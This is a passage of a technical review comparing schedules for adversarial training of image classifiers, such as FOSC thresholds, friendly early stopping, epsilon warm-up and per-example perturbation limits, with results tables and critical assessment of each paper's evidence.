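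They then measured FOSC during standard adversarial training and found that it was much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100, so PGD was finding well-converged examples most easily at the start. They took this as a sign of overfitting to strong examples, but a simpler possibility is that an early network has small or steady gradients, so almost any attack on it converges.

In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs. Final robustness improved, although they show the accuracies only in a plot. The change also raised the share of training examples with a FOSC below 0.1 late in training, from less than 30% to more than 35%. Because only the early attacks were changed, this is better evidence that strong attacks can do harm at the start.

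Their full comparison on CIFAR-10 used the same eight-layer design for every method:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.3% | 48.7% | 40.0% | 36.3% |
| Curriculum of PGD steps | 72.4% | 50.5% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
| Falling FOSC threshold | 72.2% | 52.8% | 42.4% | 37.3% |

Both curricula raised clean accuracy by about six points, but only the FOSC schedule also raised robust accuracy under the stronger attacks, by one to two points. On the WideResNet, the FOSC schedule reached 48.7% under PGD-20 and 47.3% under Carlini–Wagner, gains of 2.9 and 0.5 points over standard training, but clean accuracy fell by 2.3 points to 85.0%. On MNIST, the gain under PGD-20 was less than a point. The gain also shrank on CIFAR-10 when the perturbation limit was lowered to 2/255, because the attack's problem is easier there and there is less to schedule.

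Wang and colleagues report larger gains against attackers who cannot see the model, but these gains mostly reflect higher clean accuracy. On examples made with PGD-20 against a separate ResNet-50, the small network scored 65.6% with standard training and 72.0% with the FOSC schedule. Both scores are within a point of the corresponding clean accuracies, so the attack had almost no effect. Under the transferred Carlini–Wagner attack, the FOSC-trained network scored 72.9%, slightly more than on unaltered images.

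"On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training" also proves that training converges, up to an error proportional to the largest FOSC that the attacks leave. More updates do not remove this error, which is a reason to finish with strong attacks. But the proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave within the perturbation limit, meaning that it curves downwards in every direction. The logistic loss of a linear classifier curves upwards, so the assumption fails even for this simple model.

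### Stopping soon after misclassification

An attack run to completion can push an input well past the decision boundary, into a region where real examples of another class lie. The network then has to learn different labels for nearly identical inputs. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) call this the cross-over mixture problem in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*. Their method, friendly adversarial training, avoids it by stopping PGD soon after the network misclassifies the input.

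The parameter τ is the number of extra steps PGD takes after the model first misclassifies the example. With τ = 0, PGD stops at the first misclassification. If the model never misclassifies the example, PGD runs for its maximum of K steps, and training uses the final version. Setting τ = K gives standard adversarial training.

A limit of 0.2 and steps of 0.04 make the effect visible on the linear classifier:

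| Step | Score | Attack stops here if |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | |
| 1 | 0.16 | |
| 2 | 0.02 | |
| 3 | −0.12 | τ = 0 |
| 4 | −0.26 | τ = 1 |
| 5 | −0.40 | τ = 2 or more |

Suppose the training data again contains the negative example (0.36, 0.34, 0.26), at a distance of 0.14 from the original input. With τ = 0, the attack stops at a distance of 0.12, just short of the negative example. The fourth step moves the altered input past it, to a distance of 0.16, and training would still label the altered input positive. No linear classifier can then classify all three points correctly, because they lie on one line with the negative example between the two positives.

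Stopping early also has a theoretical justification. Robust accuracy counts an error once, however far the input lies beyond the boundary, so an upper bound on the error rate only needs to include the misclassified input with the smallest loss, plus a small margin. Zhang and colleagues prove that this bounds the error rate under attack more tightly than using the input with the largest loss. Their bound still uses the largest loss for inputs that no permitted change can push over the boundary. A tighter bound does not guarantee a more robust network, because training may minimize it less successfully.

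To show the mixing in a real network, they trained a small one on photographs of birds and deer, attacked it, and projected the outputs of its hidden layers onto two dimensions. The two classes overlapped heavily after 20-step PGD and much less with τ = 0. Overlap is close to what misclassification means, since an altered bird that the network calls a deer must resemble a deer in its later layers. The projections confirm that full PGD goes further than necessary, but they don't show that the overlap causes the drop in clean accuracy.

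#### How the difficulty rises on its own

Friendly adversarial training makes its examples harder over time without a separate schedule. As the network becomes more robust, PGD needs more steps to cause the first error. Zhang and colleagues saw the average number of gradient computations rise throughout training, with small jumps at epochs 60 and 90, when they cut the learning rate. Early in training, when PGD causes errors in few steps, the method saves much of PGD's computation.

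They tried values of τ from 0 to 10 with ten-step PGD on two networks. Clean accuracy fell steadily as τ rose, while robust accuracy improved only up to about τ = 2. They recommend values from 0 to 3. In their larger experiments, they also scheduled τ, starting at 0 and raising it by one at epochs 50 and 90 of 120.

These are the WideResNet results on CIFAR-10, all tested at a limit of about 8/255:

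| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Curriculum of PGD steps | 77.4% | 57.2% | 46.1% | 42.3% |
| Falling FOSC threshold | 85.0% | 63.5% | 48.7% | 47.3% |
| Friendly, trained at 8/255 | 89.3% | 65.5% | 46.1% | 46.8% |
| Friendly, trained at 16/255 | 87.0% | 65.9% | 49.9% | 48.7% |

Zhang and colleagues copied the table's first three rows from Wang and colleagues. The standard row in turn matches figures that Mądry and colleagues published earlier, so the table compares networks that different teams trained with different code. The friendly rows are medians of five runs, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.5 points.

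At the same training limit, friendly training gained two points of clean accuracy and left robust accuracy under PGD-20 and Carlini–Wagner almost unchanged. The larger gains in robust accuracy in the last row come from a network trained at twice that limit. They show that early stopping makes a larger limit usable, but they don't measure the effect of early stopping alone.

The method also works with TRADES, where β sets the weight on changes in the prediction:

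| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.6% | 56.4% | 49.1% | not given |
| Friendly TRADES, β = 1, trained at 8/255 | 89.9% | 61.0% | 49.7% | 49.4% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.9% | 61.1% | 56.6% | 54.5% |
| Friendly TRADES, β = 6, trained at 8/255 | 86.6% | 62.0% | 56.0% | 54.3% |
| Friendly TRADES, β = 6, trained at 16/255 | 84.4% | 61.7% | 57.1% | 54.4% |

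The TRADES rows here again come from the original TRADES paper. Zhang and colleagues also retested its released network using PGD-20 with a random start. Its robust accuracy was 57.2%, compared with 56.7% for the friendly version trained at 8/255. With β = 6, early stopping raised clean accuracy by about 1.5 points and lowered robust accuracy by about half a point.

The trade-off was worse with MART, a training loss that gives extra weight to images the network gets wrong. Clean accuracy rose from 83.6% to 86.4%, but accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack fell from 53.7% to 52.3%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness need not reduce clean accuracy. However, the best network they trained with friendly adversarial training in these comparisons has about 90% clean accuracy, roughly five points below an ordinarily trained WideResNet.

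The equation and the printed algorithm for the TRADES version differ, which matters for reproducing it. The equation applies the ordinary loss to the clean image, as TRADES does, but the algorithm applies it to the altered image.

### Limiting the curvature of the loss

Sitawarin and colleagues start from the idea that strong attacks make the loss surface rough. On such a surface the slope changes sharply as the weights move, so an update that should lower the loss can overshoot, and training can settle on a poor solution. They write a curriculum as a constraint on the attack:

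$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \psi(x+\delta) \le \lambda$$

The function ψ measures how difficult the altered input is, and λ is the maximum difficulty allowed at the current stage. The trainer raises λ until the constraint has no effect. A FOSC threshold has the same form, with ψ equal to negative FOSC.

#### The two measures of difficulty

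Their first measure is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. This eigenvalue measures how sharply the loss curves in its most curved direction. Calculating it exactly at every PGD step would be far too slow, so Sitawarin and colleagues estimate it from the change in the loss when they move the weights slightly along the gradient. The rank correlation between the estimated and true values was 0.61 to 0.65 in the three networks they checked.

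Curvature estimates vary too much between networks for a fixed threshold, so at each PGD step the method ranks the images in a batch by estimated curvature and alters only the flattest fraction, λ. In one schedule, λ rises from 80% to 100% by epoch 30.

More basically, curvature is a flawed measure of difficulty because it can be the same for inputs the network classifies easily and inputs it gets badly wrong. For the logistic loss, the second derivative with respect to the score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct label. This is 0.09 whether p is 0.9 or 0.1, so a constraint on curvature can admit very hard inputs as readily as easy ones.

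The second measure avoids this by using the network's probabilities. It is the highest probability of any wrong label minus the probability of the correct one, so it ranges from −1 for a confident correct answer to 1 for a confident error and is zero on the decision boundary. It controls curvature only indirectly, but it takes almost no extra computation because PGD already computes the probabilities.

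In the linear example with a limit of 0.2, the gap is 0.06 after step 3, 0.13 after step 4 and 0.197 after step 5. With λ = 0 the attack stops at step 3, as friendly training does with τ = 0. With λ = 0.1 it stops at step 4, and with λ = 0.2 it runs to the end. Unlike τ, λ limits how confident the error may be, however many steps the attack takes to reach it.

With two classes, limiting the gap is the same as capping the loss at −log((1 − λ)/2). Stopping PGD when it passes this cap solves the constrained problem exactly, provided that PGD can reach the cap whenever some permitted input does. With more classes, stopping there gives only an approximate solution.

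#### Results

Sitawarin and colleagues tested all their networks with AutoAttack. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy:

| Data and network | Standard | Curvature limit | Probability-gap limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 80.7% / 45.2% | 81.9% / 44.9% | 84.0% / 44.5% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 86.2% / 49.7% | 85.6% / 47.3% | 86.8% / 50.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 51.8% / 21.9% | 56.6% / 22.3% | 57.9% / 22.9% |
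| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 60.8% / 24.5% | 61.3% / 25.4% | 63.0% / 24.6% |
| Imagenette, limit 16/255 | 49.1% / 28.0% | 69.1% / 35.5% | 72.2% / 31.3% |
| MNIST, limit 0.45 | 11.2% / 11.2% | 98.4% / 54.1% | 97.9% / 58.5% |

Imagenette is a ten-class set of larger photographs. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the limit was 8/255, the probability-gap method mostly raised clean accuracy, by up to six points, and changed robust accuracy by about one point in either direction. The comparison doesn't report how much results varied across repeated runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The curvature method was less reliable and took about 50% more computation than standard training, while the probability-gap method was slightly faster.

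The gains were much larger on the harder tasks. With a limit of 0.45 on MNIST, standard training produced a network that gave the same answer to every image, the same collapse that Mądry and colleagues had seen in small networks. Sitawarin and colleagues could not prevent it at limits of 0.35 or more by changing the optimizer, learning rate or random seed. Both of their methods avoided it, as did the FOSC schedule, which reached 65.7% robust accuracy. These results are the clearest case for starting with weak attacks. The FOSC schedule lost its advantage in an easier setting, CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where it scored two to four points below standard training under AutoAttack.

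The evidence that smoothness explains the gains is weaker. Both methods produced flatter loss surfaces, and the probability-gap method gave the flattest by two of three measures. But the curvature method had the smallest gap between training and test robust accuracy, at 2.08 points, compared with 2.33 for the probability-gap method and 2.42 for standard training. The paper describes this order as consistent with the Hessian measurements, although those rank the probability-gap network as the flattest. The 0.09-point difference between the probability-gap and standard networks is also smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

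### A FOSC schedule for a vision-language model

All these experiments trained a network from scratch. *DAC-LoRA* (Umrajkar, 2025) found that a pretrained network could also collapse under strong early attacks, even though it starts with useful features. The paper adapted CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using only four labelled images per class. It used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

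The method lowers a FOSC threshold from 0.1 to zero, as Wang and colleagues do. Its loss combines the ordinary loss on the altered image with a penalty, similar in purpose to the one in TRADES, for differences between the model's internal representations of the clean and altered images. Umrajkar compared it with LoRA on clean images and LoRA on PGD examples of fixed strength. Each cell again gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, here under PGD-20 with the larger of two CLIP image encoders:

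| Data | Clean images only | Fixed-strength PGD | FOSC schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 95.2% / 29.2% | 82.6% / 61.0% | 94.2% / 72.9% |
| DTD (textures) | 63.7% / 6.7% | 37.6% / 19.5% | 55.2% / 31.4% |
| Oxford Pets | 81.0% / 10.1% | 4.8% / 3.2% | 82.0% / 44.5% |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 80.4% / 4.0% | 1.1% / 1.1% | 71.9% / 37.8% |

Fixed-strength PGD reduced the model's accuracy almost to chance on Oxford Pets and UCF101, and the other encoder also collapsed on these two datasets. The FOSC schedule avoided this collapse in all eight cases.

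The experiment does not show that the schedule is the reason for the stability. Umrajkar describes the baseline only as naive, fixed-strength PGD fine-tuning and does not say whether it had the representation penalty or the same training limit. A fixed attack with the penalty and a limit of 2/255, which he gives for the scheduled method, might have been stable too.

The test limit is also uncertain. The description of the experiment gives 8/255, but a second table lists the same robust accuracies for 2/255 and lower ones for 8/255, such as 65.3% on Caltech101 and 27.5% on Oxford Pets. If the second table is right, the headline figures measure robustness to changes a quarter as large as stated.

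### Varying the precision of each step

An attack can also become stronger without taking more steps, if each step uses a more accurate gradient. Spiking-PGD, the layer-skipping attack of Hou and colleagues, controls this accuracy with a threshold, ρ, between 0 and 1. For a linear layer A with input aₜ at step t, the output is

$$o_t = A(a_t - a_{t-1}) + o_{t-1}$$

If the input has changed by less than ρ relative to its size, the method leaves out the first term and reuses the old output. With ρ = 0, the calculation is the same as in ordinary PGD. A higher ρ saves computation but lets errors build up, which weakens the attack. Reuse also breaks the path used to compute gradients, so the method supplies a substitute gradient for the skipped layers.

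A trainer could therefore start with a high ρ and lower it over time, which would strengthen the attack without changing the limit or the number of steps. This would save computation early in training, when the methods above suggest that a weak attack is enough. Hou and colleagues' adversarial training results are a reason to use the method to save computation, but they are not evidence that ordering the examples this way makes a network more robust.

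### Attack strength and the size of the change

Perturbations can grow with the number of PGD steps even when the perturbation limit is fixed. On the linear classifier, PGD produces (0.42, 0.28, 0.32) after two steps of 0.04, which is also the worst input at a limit of 0.08. For that classifier, a schedule that adds steps of fixed size is identical to one that raises the limit.

In a deep network the two differ, but stopping early still tends to produce smaller perturbations. Sitawarin and colleagues found that the average perturbation size on CIFAR-10 grew during training under both of their methods. Raising λ lets the attack go further, and a more robust network also needs larger perturbations before an input reaches the same difficulty. Their gains could therefore come from weaker attacks, smaller perturbations or both.

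Wang and colleagues' test with FGSM in the first 20 epochs separates the two effects better. FGSM perturbations are as large as the limit allows but poorly aimed. Starting with them still improved final robustness, which suggests that a weak attack can help even when the changes are not small. To find out which effect it relies on, a team can log the average perturbation size alongside FOSC at every epoch and compare its schedule with one that raises the perturbation limit to match those sizes.

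## Changing the perturbation limit over time and between examples

A trainer can also make examples harder by raising the perturbation limit, which is simpler to schedule than attack strength because only one number changes from epoch to epoch. The limit can rise uniformly for the whole training set or differ between examples.

### Why a large limit can stall early training

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, show how a large limit can stop a classifier from learning anything. Their simplest case has one weight, θ, and one input, 1.0. The loss is log(1 + e^θ), so a more negative weight is better. An attack with limit ε lowers the input when θ is negative and raises it when θ is positive, which adds ε|θ| to the exponent. These are the losses at a weight of zero, close to where training usually starts, and at −1:

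| Limit | Loss at θ = 0 | Loss at θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.313 |
| 0.6 | 0.693 | 0.513 |
| 1.2 | 0.693 | 0.798 |

With a limit of 1.2, the attack can change the input's sign, so any weight other than zero increases the loss. The best classifier then gives the same answer for every input. Liu and colleagues prove that every linear classifier has a limit beyond which this happens.

Smaller limits still slow training down. When the weight is just below zero, the slope of the loss is 0.5 without an attack but 0.2 with a limit of 0.6. The slope also jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 as the weight crosses zero, because the worst input is 0.4 for a slightly negative weight and 1.6 for a slightly positive one. Liu and colleagues call this gradient scattering and prove that the largest possible jump grows in proportion to ε.

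The result about constant classifiers doesn't carry over to deep networks, so the researchers measured the gradients of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. In the first 2,000 updates, networks with larger perturbation limits had smaller gradients, stayed closer to their initial weights and reduced their training error more slowly. In the last 2,000 updates, these networks had larger gradients than the others, so their weights kept moving instead of settling.

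In a narrow network, a large limit can also push every neuron in a layer to output zero on all the training data. No gradient passes through such a layer, so the network can't recover and gives the same output for every input, as did some of the small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained.

### Warm-up and periodic schedules

The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose is a warm-up, which starts with a small limit and raises it over D epochs. At epoch d, the linear version sets

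$$\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_{\min} + (\epsilon_{\max} - \epsilon_{\min})\,\frac{d}{D}$$

The cosine version replaces d/D with ½(1 − cos(πd/D)), which rises more slowly at first. If ε_min is zero and ε_max is 8/255, the limit a quarter of the way through the warm-up is 2/255 in the linear version and about 1.2/255 in the cosine version. Both versions then clip the result to between zero and the target limit. A negative ε_min therefore keeps the limit at zero at the start of the warm-up, and an ε_max above the target makes the limit reach the target early.

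On MNIST with a limit of 0.4, both warm-ups worked with a wider range of learning rates than a constant limit did. Warming up the learning rate instead did not bring similar benefits.

The periodic schedule repeats the warm-up. On CIFAR-10 it divides 200 epochs into three periods, resetting the limit and the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150. The trainer saves the network at the end of each period and combines the predictions of all three. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then the lowest accuracy under any of five attacks:

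| Data and network | Periods | Constant limit | Linear warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | One | 98.4% / 80.4% | 98.9% / 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | One | 71.8% / 41.4% | 76.4% / 41.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | Three | 71.7% / 43.4% | 78.1% / 44.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | One | 81.4% / 42.7% | 81.5% / 44.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Three | 79.0% / 49.0% | 79.7% / 49.3% |

Warm-up mainly improved the clean accuracy of VGG and, with one period, the robust accuracy of ResNet-18. Liu and colleagues write that their schedules beat a constant limit in all cases, but the cosine schedule on VGG with one period did not. Its lowest accuracy was 41.1%, and the difference from the constant limit is within the variation between runs.

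Most of the periodic schedule's benefit comes from the learning-rate resets and the three-network ensemble rather than from changing the limit. With a constant limit, these two raised ResNet-18's robust accuracy by 6.3 points, and warm-up added another 0.3. The ensemble triples the computation for each prediction, which the paper's claim of no computational overhead doesn't account for.

*Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) summarizes other results for networks trained from scratch, which are mixed. Pang and others (2021) found that linear warm-up brought limited gains in ResNets, while Debenedetti and others (2023) found that it improved both clean and robust accuracy in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Ding and others (2020) also raised the limit linearly and saw gains only at a large limit of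 24/255.

A plausible explanation is that warm-up helps when training would otherwise stall. A ResNet on CIFAR-10 learns reasonably well under the full limit of 8/255 from the start, so warm-up has little to improve. Similarly, weak early attacks helped most on MNIST at limits where standard training collapsed.

### Epsilon-Scheduling for pretrained models

Strong early attacks can disrupt a pretrained network too, as the CLIP experiments suggested. Ngnawé and colleagues studied this in models pretrained without adversarial examples, a group that includes nearly all widely used models in public repositories. With a limit of only 1/255, adversarial fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by up to 14% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. At 4/255, the drop was at least 10% on every dataset they tried, and some models ended below 5% clean accuracy.

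Ngnawé and colleagues trace the problem to a delay in learning the task. In ordinary fine-tuning, validation accuracy rises from the first epoch. In 50 epochs of training with a fixed limit of 4/255, it stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 on Caltech-256 (everyday objects), about epoch 25 on Stanford Cars, and until after epoch 30 on FGVC-Aircraft. Longer delays were correlated with lower final accuracy, at above 90%. A hard task could produce both, so this doesn't prove that the delay causes the loss, and they leave open whether other factors contribute.

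Their method, Epsilon-Scheduling, multiplies the target limit by a factor α(t) that depends on the epoch t:

$$\alpha(t) = \min\left(1,\; \max\left(0,\; \frac{t - T_1}{T_2 - T_1}\right)\right)$$

The network trains on unaltered images until epoch T₁. The perturbation limit then rises until it reaches its target at epoch T₂, and stays there for the rest of training. In a 50-epoch run, T₁ is 12 and T₂ is 37. With a target of 4/255, the limit is 1.28/255 at epoch 20 and 2.88/255 at epoch 30.

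They took both settings from their most difficult case, the SWIN vision transformer on the aircraft data, where ordinary fine-tuning reached 90% of its final validation accuracy by epoch 11. T₂ matches the average delay under a fixed limit, about 37 epochs. The schedule is also a special case of Liu and colleagues' clipped linear warm-up, with D = 50, ε_min at −0.48 times the target and ε_max at 1.52 times the target.

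#### Gains and costs

The experiments covered six pretrained models. SWIN and ViT are vision transformers, ConvNeXt and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, and the other two are CLIP versions of ViT and ConvNeXt. These are the results for SWIN at 4/255, with clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under a ten-step attack:

| Data | Fixed limit | Epsilon-Scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| FGVC-Aircraft | 7.70% / 4.80% | 73.80% / 32.00% |
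| Stanford Cars | 60.20% / 29.70% | 84.70% / 43.20% |
| CUB (birds) | 72.25% / 41.87% | 82.29% / 41.61% |
| Caltech-256 | 79.97% / 57.16% | 85.43% / 56.39% |
| Stanford Dogs | 61.89% / 26.89% | 72.70% / 24.32% |

On aircraft, the network failed with a fixed limit but was usable with the schedule. On cars, the schedule improved both clean and robust accuracy by a wide margin. On dogs, it raised clean accuracy by 10.8 points but lowered robust accuracy by 2.6 points. Two other tables in the paper give the fixed-limit robust accuracy on cars as 31.90%, which makes the gain in robust accuracy on cars slightly smaller.

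The schedule raised clean accuracy in all 30 combinations of model and dataset. It raised robust accuracy in 21 of them at 4/255 and, according to the published figures, in 27 at 8/255. In each of the nine exceptions at 4/255, training with a fixed limit had already produced a network with at least 56% clean accuracy. So where fixed-limit training already works, the schedule is likely to trade robust accuracy for clean accuracy rather than improve both.

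ResNet-50's clean accuracy on cars also rose from 4.2% to 70.0%, and its robust accuracy from 2.9% to 19.3%. Whether a schedule helps therefore depends on more than the type of network.

Two checks make these results more credible. Ngnawé and colleagues tuned the learning rate for the fixed limit and reused it for the schedule, so better tuning cannot explain the gains. They also tested SWIN with AutoAttack, which lowered the scheduled network's robust accuracy on cars only from 43.2% to 42.0%.

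A schedule also reduces the average limit, which could raise clean accuracy on its own. Over 50 epochs, the limit in Epsilon-Scheduling averages half the target. Ngnawé and colleagues compared it with drawing a random limit between zero and the target for each epoch, which gives the same average. Training with random limits often failed much as training with a fixed limit did, except on easier data such as Caltech-256. The order of the limits therefore matters here, probably because random draws put large limits into the first epochs.

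The schedule only partly substitutes for robust pretraining. An adversarially pretrained SWIN model with a fixed limit of 4/255 reached 74.0% clean and 56.5% robust accuracy on aircraft. The ordinary SWIN model with the schedule matched its clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy was 24.5 points lower. Applying the schedule to the robust model raised clean accuracy by 3.2 points but lowered robust accuracy by 6.6, so a team that starts from a robust model should try a fixed limit first.

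### Limits set for each example

A single limit applies equally to inputs near the decision boundary and inputs far from it. For the linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5), an ℓ∞ limit of 0.086 is enough to flip the classification of an input with a score of 0.3, but an input with a score of 1.4 requires a limit of 0.4. With a common limit of 0.1, the attack can therefore fool the classifier on the first input but not the second.

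*Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (Fakorede, Atsague and Tian, 2024) describes two early methods that fit the limit to each input. Instance-adaptive adversarial training (Balaji and others, 2019) starts with a large limit for each example and adjusts it according to whether PGD can cause an error within it. Margin maximization, or MMA (Ding and others, 2020), uses a bisection search to look for the smallest change that causes an error. The search repeatedly halves the range of possible sizes and needs extra computation. For the two inputs above, MMA would find sizes near 0.086 and 0.4.

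Both methods keep altered inputs close to the decision boundary, much as friendly adversarial training does by stopping the attack early. Neither has a strong record on robust accuracy. Fakorede and colleagues note that Balaji and others reported lower accuracy under PGD than standard adversarial training achieves. Fakorede and colleagues also tested MMA themselves and found a serious weakness under AutoAttack.

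#### Vulnerability-aware limits

Fakorede and colleagues avoid the search by computing each limit from the network's probabilities on the unaltered input:

$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon \, e^{\alpha d_i}$$

Here ε is 8/255, and d is the probability of the correct label minus the highest probability of any wrong label. The constant α controls how much the limit varies with d. With α = 0.58, the paper's value for standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the limit ranges from 4.5/255 for a confident error to 14.3/255 for a confident correct answer.

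The reasoning is that an attack with the same limit raises the loss less on inputs that the network classifies confidently. In the linear classifier with the logistic loss, an attack with a limit of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.164 on an input with a score of 0.3, but by only 0.020 on one with a score of 3. Fakorede and colleagues present the general claim as a theorem about first-order attacks. It cannot hold for every deep network, because the loss may be nearly flat around an input that the network gets wrong, but it is a reasonable guide.

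A second version replaces d with a measure of how far all the probabilities are from the correct label's probability. Some of the resulting limits conflict with the stated aim of giving misclassified inputs smaller limits. With ten classes and α = 0.62, an input gets a limit of 8/255 if the network assigns every class the same probability, but 9.7/255 if the network confidently misclassifies it.

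Because large limits can stall training, Fakorede and colleagues used a limit of 4/255 for every example in the first 80 of 110 epochs, then introduced the separate limits. They tested several methods on a WideResNet for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255. One of the attacks, SPSA, estimates gradients from the network's outputs without access to its weights.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Carlini–Wagner | SPSA | AutoAttack |
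|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.21% | 56.12% | 54.95% | 61.05% | 51.92% |
| Vulnerability-aware limits | 86.82% | 59.18% | 57.36% | 63.07% | 54.16% |
| MMA | 86.29% | 57.12% | 57.59% | 59.87% | 44.52% |
| GAIRAT (weighted examples) | 85.41% | 60.76% | 45.02% | 52.32% | 42.29% |

The vulnerability-aware limits raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.2 points over standard training without lowering clean accuracy. With a smaller network, they gained 2.0 points on CIFAR-10, 3.8 on SVHN and 1.8 on Tiny-ImageNet.

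This comparison does not show that the gain comes from treating examples differently. The new method also adds a long warm-up at half the limit and then trains on many inputs with limits well above 8/255. Training beyond the test limit can raise robust accuracy by itself, as it did for friendly adversarial training. A fairer comparison would give the standard network the same warm-up, then train it with a single limit equal to the average of the per-example limits.

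MMA looks slightly better than standard training under PGD-20 and the Carlini–Wagner attack but is 7.4 points worse under AutoAttack, so testing it with only the first two attacks would lead to the wrong conclusion.

#### Sharing one limit across a graph

A limit can also apply to the total change across many examples, and the attack then chooses how to divide it among them. In *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026) analyse networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, using the features of each node and its neighbours. For a simplified linear network with one ℓ2 limit on the total change, they prove that a worst-case attack changes each node in proportion to the square root of one more than its number of links. The attack therefore changes a paper with 15 links twice as much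 as a paper with three.

This formula also gives the direction of the change, so the attack needs no gradient steps. Mafi and colleagues built a training method on the formula and report that, on two citation networks, the method recovers a substantial fraction of the accuracy lost to the attack. This is weaker evidence of robustness than resistance to a different attack would be, because the training was based on the same attack.

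### Two dynamic methods with doubtful results

Two papers from June 2025 set the limit from several signals at once. Mitkiy, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Epsilon Scheduling*, use

$$\epsilon_x = \epsilon_{\min} + \lambda\,\sigma(x)$$

The score σ(x) is a weighted sum of three quantities, each scaled to between 0 and 1 within the batch: the size of the loss gradient at the input, the entropy of the predicted probabilities (which is high when the probabilities are close to equal), and the variation in predictions when parts of the network are randomly switched off. *Learnable Dynamic Epsilon Scheduling for Instance-Aware Adversarial Training* (Mitkiy, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network that trains alongside the classifier.

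Both methods give larger limits to uncertain inputs near the boundary, which is the opposite of what Fakorede and colleagues do. Both papers also report better results than every method they compare with, so at first sight the two approaches contradict each other. But the reported results are hard to trust. These are the accuracies under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all for the same WideResNet design:

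| Training | First dynamic paper | Second dynamic paper | Fakorede and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.8% | 44.8% | 51.92% |
| MMA | 50.5% | 50.5% | 44.52% |
| Dynamic limits, weighted sum | 53.1% | 50.8% | not tested |
| Dynamic limits, learned | not tested | 53.3% | not tested |

The standard network in the dynamic papers is about seven points weaker than the one Fakorede and colleagues trained. Against the stronger baseline, the dynamic methods' advantage shrinks from more than 8 points to between 1 and 1.5. The two groups also disagree about whether MMA is better or worse than standard training.

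The weighted-sum method scores 53.1% in the first paper and 50.8% in the second, although both describe the same training setup and report identical results for every other method. The second paper's claim that learning the weights improves robustness depends on the lower score, since the gain over the higher one is only 0.2 points.

Neither paper gives values for ε_min or λ, so nobody can reproduce the limits from the description, and both credit MMA to the wrong authors and conference. The second paper reports that an epoch of standard training took 105 seconds on one V100 graphics card, apparently with a 20-step attack. That would require about 10,000 forward and backward passes per second, which is implausibly fast for a network of this size.

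The learned version's objective also has a flaw. It trains the small network to reduce the loss on adversarial examples, and a smaller limit never raises the worst-case loss. The easiest way to reduce the loss is therefore to shrink every limit to ε_min, and the paper doesn't explain what prevents this. Until another team reproduces the results, they are not a sound basis for choosing between larger and smaller limits near the boundary.

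### Weighting examples by closeness to the boundary

GAIRAT (geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training) keeps the same perturbation limit for every example but gives examples closer to the decision boundary more weight in the loss.

Suppose a batch contains the two inputs with scores of 0.3 and 3. After an attack with a limit of 0.1, their losses are 0.718 and 0.068, so the first accounts for 91% of the total. If the trainer gives them weights of 1.5 and 0.5, the first input's share rises to 97%. These weights leave the altered inputs unchanged, whereas different limits would change them and therefore change which parts of the region around each original the network learns to handle.

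In tests by Fakorede and colleagues, GAIRAT was 4.6 points more accurate than standard training under PGD-20, but 9.9 points less accurate under the Carlini–Wagner attack and 9.6 points less accurate under AutoAttack. If these tests are right, the apparent gain came from PGD failing to find some of the model's errors.

The SPSA results support this reading. SPSA has no access to the network's weights, so it should do less damage than PGD, which does. This holds for the standard network, whose accuracy is 61% under SPSA and 56% under PGD. But GAIRAT's accuracy is lower under SPSA (52%) than under PGD-20 (61%), which suggests that its gradients mislead PGD. The accuracy of MAIL, another method that gives more weight to examples near the boundary, also fell from 60.5% under PGD-20 to 47.1% under AutoAttack.

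Fakorede and colleagues tested competitors to their own method, so independent tests would be more persuasive. But they took the weighting settings from the original papers, and an 18-point gap between PGD-20 and AutoAttack is too large to attribute to minor differences in training.

### Choosing a schedule

A short run with the full limit from the start can show whether a schedule is necessary. If clean and robust accuracy both stay near chance for several epochs, and the losses on clean and altered inputs are almost equal, the network is barely responding to its input and needs a warm-up that begins with a smaller limit. Ngnawé and colleagues saw nearly equal losses during the first 20 epochs of fixed-limit training on cars. If both accuracies rise from the beginning, a warm-up may still add a percentage point or two, and it is worth comparing with the fixed limit before adopting it.

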